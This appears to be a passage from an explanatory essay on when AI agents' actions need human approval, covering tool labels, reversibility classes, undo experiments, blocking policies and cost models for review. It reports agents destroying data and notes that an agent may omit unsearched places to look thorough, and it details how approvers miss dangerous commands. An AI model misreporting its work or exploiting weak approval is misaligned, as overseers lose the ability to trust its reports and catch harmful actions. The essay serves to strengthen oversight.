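The study didn't measure how well anyone understood the text, and machine translation would probably remove unusual wording from a human's writing too. The coding comparison used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where people write for strangers. Notes between colleagues might be almost as cryptic as the models' reports, but colleagues share background knowledge that an approver from the finance team wouldn't have.

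### Labels on tools

An approver doesn't have to rely only on the model's description if the tool itself has a label. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, has four such labels, which it calls hints:

| Hint | What it marks | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
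| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with systems or people outside | True |

A program that follows the cautious defaults will treat an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy data. But whoever supplies the tool also supplies the label, and Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* warns developers that the label may not be accurate. It says programs should never base decisions on labels from a server they don't trust.

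Even an accurate hint can be too coarse, because it applies to the whole tool. A tool that runs any SQL command has the same hints whether the agent is looking up one order or deleting the orders table. The hints also leave out whether anyone can undo the action, which is often what an approver most needs to know. Developers have made five separate proposals for new hints, and one would add this information.

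### Five levels of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposed a more detailed system called Reversibility Classes. It rates each action by what it would take to recover if the action succeeds but turns out to be a mistake.

| Level | Name | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state, which nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify |
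| R2 | Compensable | A further action that gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget that someone approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone |

Deleting the PocketOS volume would be R3 in hindsight, because only the hosting company could restore the data. Emailing a customer is R4, because the customer may already have read the message. The rating can depend on the details of a command. Any tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless it has trusted hints.

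The researchers rated 536 tools and found comparable hints for 481. They converted the hints into levels by a fixed rule. For example, any tool that changes something and deals with outside systems became R4. The levels from the hints differed from the researchers' own ratings for 118 of these tools, with 85 higher and 33 lower.

Only some of these differences affect whether an agent needs approval. If approval starts at R2, 20 tools would need it under the ratings but not under the hints, and 41 would need it under the hints but not under the ratings.

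These differences aren't necessarily errors in the hints, because nobody independent has checked the ratings. AI helped to draft them, and the only reviewer was Sufi, one of the two authors. His 148 ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. He gave 139 of these by approving batches that an AI had proposed, much like approving an agent's commands.

The labels may not save approvers much time either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

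### Undoing a change after other people have made theirs

The paper's recovery experiments are more useful to an approver than its ratings. The researchers made small changes to files, a Git repository and a database, then tried to undo them. In some trials, somebody else had changed something before the researchers tried to undo their own change.

| Action | How they undid it | No later change | After a later change |
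|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore a saved copy of the whole file | The original came back | The other person's edit was gone |
| Save a Git commit | Move the branch back by one commit | The earlier state came back | The other person's commit came off the branch and the agent's stayed |
| Create a database table | Delete the table | The earlier state came back | A row that someone had added was gone |
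| Update a database row | Write the old value back only if the row still held the agent's value | The old value came back | The other person's value stayed |

There were exceptions even without later changes. Undoing a commit made during an unfinished merge lost Git's record of the merge, and deleting one kind of table left an empty internal table behind.

The tests show why an approver should ask more than whether an undo exists. In the table example, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but someone's work had disappeared. The shop lost its orders in the same way when it restored Monday's copy of the database. The tests used only two to four small examples of each situation, so they can't show how often an undo fails.

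An undo can protect later work if it first checks whether anything has changed. In the file tests, a method that combined both people's edits kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both people had edited the same line, the method stopped and left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

The rename's level therefore depends on how the shop plans to undo it. If the shop plans to rename the column back, the change is probably R1, at least until somebody outside the shop has seen a faulty report. If it plans to restore Monday's copy instead, the level is worse than R1 and gets worse with every new order.

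### Blocking a change or sending it to a person

A system that estimates how reversible a change is also needs a rule for acting on that estimate. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) test a strict one in *POLAR*. Before an agent changes anything, their program uses hand-written rules to look for a series of steps that would undo the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and blocks the change if the lowest score is below 0.8.

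POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of simulated customer service. Four of the models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model on those tasks, did worse with POLAR in all three areas. Kang and colleagues point out that task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. The lower scores may be partly because customers sometimes want actions that can't be undone. For those actions, asking a person seems better than refusing.

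*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses whether to run an action, check it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person, based on how reversible the action is, how likely it is to be wrong and how much damage it would do. In a simulation, the program had serious failures in 7.02% of tasks and sent 8.7% of actions to a person. When it used only the chance of error, 14.75% of tasks had serious failures. A simpler rule that multiplied the chance of error by the damage had serious failures in 5.82% of tasks, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person.

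However, the simulation involved no people. Its figure for human approval, which removes 96% of the errors in an action, is an assumption, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. CASEL's results suggest where careful attention would be most useful, but they don't show that an ordinary approval prompt would make people pay that attention.

### When a check is worth its cost

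Su and colleagues extend their rule for updating a component before a change, so that it also covers checking the component first. With the same risk $\beta$ and the same costs, $c_{\text{act}}$ for a fix and $c_{\text{dmg}}$ for a breakage, a check that costs $c_{\text{chk}}$ is worthwhile when

$$c_{\text{chk}} + \beta c_{\text{act}} < \min(c_{\text{act}},\ \beta c_{\text{dmg}})$$

The left side is the expected cost of checking first and then fixing the component only if it would break. The right side is the lower of two expected costs, that of fixing it without checking and that of leaving it alone.

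A fix costs 5, a breakage 25 and a check 1, in round numbers that keep the ratios from the paper's experiments. The average cost is then $25\beta$ for leaving the component alone, 5 for fixing it, and $1 + 5\beta$ for checking first.

| Chance of a breakage | Leave it alone | Check first | Fix it without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **0.5** | 1.1 | 5 |
| 30% | 7.5 | **2.5** | 5 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 5.5 | **5** |

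Checking has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when $1 + 5\beta < 25\beta$, which means $\beta$ is above 5%. It has a lower expected loss than an immediate fix when $1 + 5\beta < 5$, which means $\beta$ is below 80%. So the team should leave the component alone when $\beta$ is below 5%, check it between 5% and 80%, and fix it without checking above 80%.

This assumes that the check is always right, as a test on a perfect copy might be. Human reviewers miss things. Suppose a reviewer catches a share $s$ of breakages and never raises a false alarm. When a breakage is coming, the team pays 5 for a fix if the reviewer catches it and 25 for the damage if she doesn't, so the expected cost of review is

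$$1 + \beta\,[5s + 25(1-s)] = 1 + \beta(25 - 20s)$$

Comparing this with $25\beta$ and 5, as before, gives the range in which review is worth its cost:

| Share of breakages caught | Review pays above | Review pays below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 80% |
| 75% | 7% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 27% |
| 25% | Never | Never |

A reviewer who misses half the breakages is therefore useful only when the risk is between 10% and about 27%. If 30% of column renames break a report, asking her would cost 5.5 on average, while protecting the report without asking her would cost 5. False alarms would lead to unnecessary fixes, so a reviewer who sometimes raised them would be useful over an even smaller range of risks.

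With these values, a review that counts as a loss of 1 would never be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only 13.6% of breakages, as the testers did with dangerous commands. The loss would have to be less than about 0.54 for the review to be worthwhile at some level of risk. A quick click probably involves a smaller loss than that, but dozens of clicks seem to make people less attentive to the next one.

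The rule also needs a probability, and the model's estimate may be wrong. If the agent estimates a 2% risk when the true figure is 30%, the team will leave the report alone and lose 7.5 on average instead of 2.5. A record of how often similar changes have broken something would help the team check the estimate.

### Which changes deserve a person's attention

Asking a person about harmless commands or changes that the agent can easily reverse makes little sense. Some risky changes don't need a person's judgement either, because the team can require a precaution every time. For example, the shop could set its harness to require that every column rename keep the old column beside the new one for a while.

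People should review changes that could do serious or lasting damage and that have no easy precaution, especially when a person might know something the model can't look up. For example, a person may know that the accountant uses a spreadsheet, or whether the company would accept an hour without its website to finish a migration tonight.

This affects whom the agent should ask. The developer knows hardly more about the finance team's reports than the model does, so her approval adds little. Someone in finance couldn't judge the SQL but could answer "Do you use the column called `total` in the orders table?" An agent may learn more by asking several people a question like this than by asking a single engineer to approve a command.

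For changes that do need approval, the request should include evidence that doesn't depend on the model's word. For the rename, it might look like this:

| What the approver needs to know | What the model might write | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What will change | "Tidies up column naming" | The harness's reading of the live connection, with the database's name and the old and new column names |
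| What uses it | "No dependants found" | A log of every program that read the column in the past month, and a list of the places nobody searched |
| What somebody has tested | "Tested successfully" | The harness's record of the tests and of what the test copy left out |
| How to undo it | "Restore the backup" | The exact steps, who can carry them out, what later work they would erase, and the result of a practice run |

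An agent can easily leave out the list of places that nobody searched, because it will look more thorough if it reports only what it found. But that list could lead an approver to the accountant, whose spreadsheet probably wouldn't show up in the log or a search. If the agent mentions in its request that nobody has checked the staff's own files, an approver who has worked at the shop for a year might remember the spreadsheet and ask her about it.
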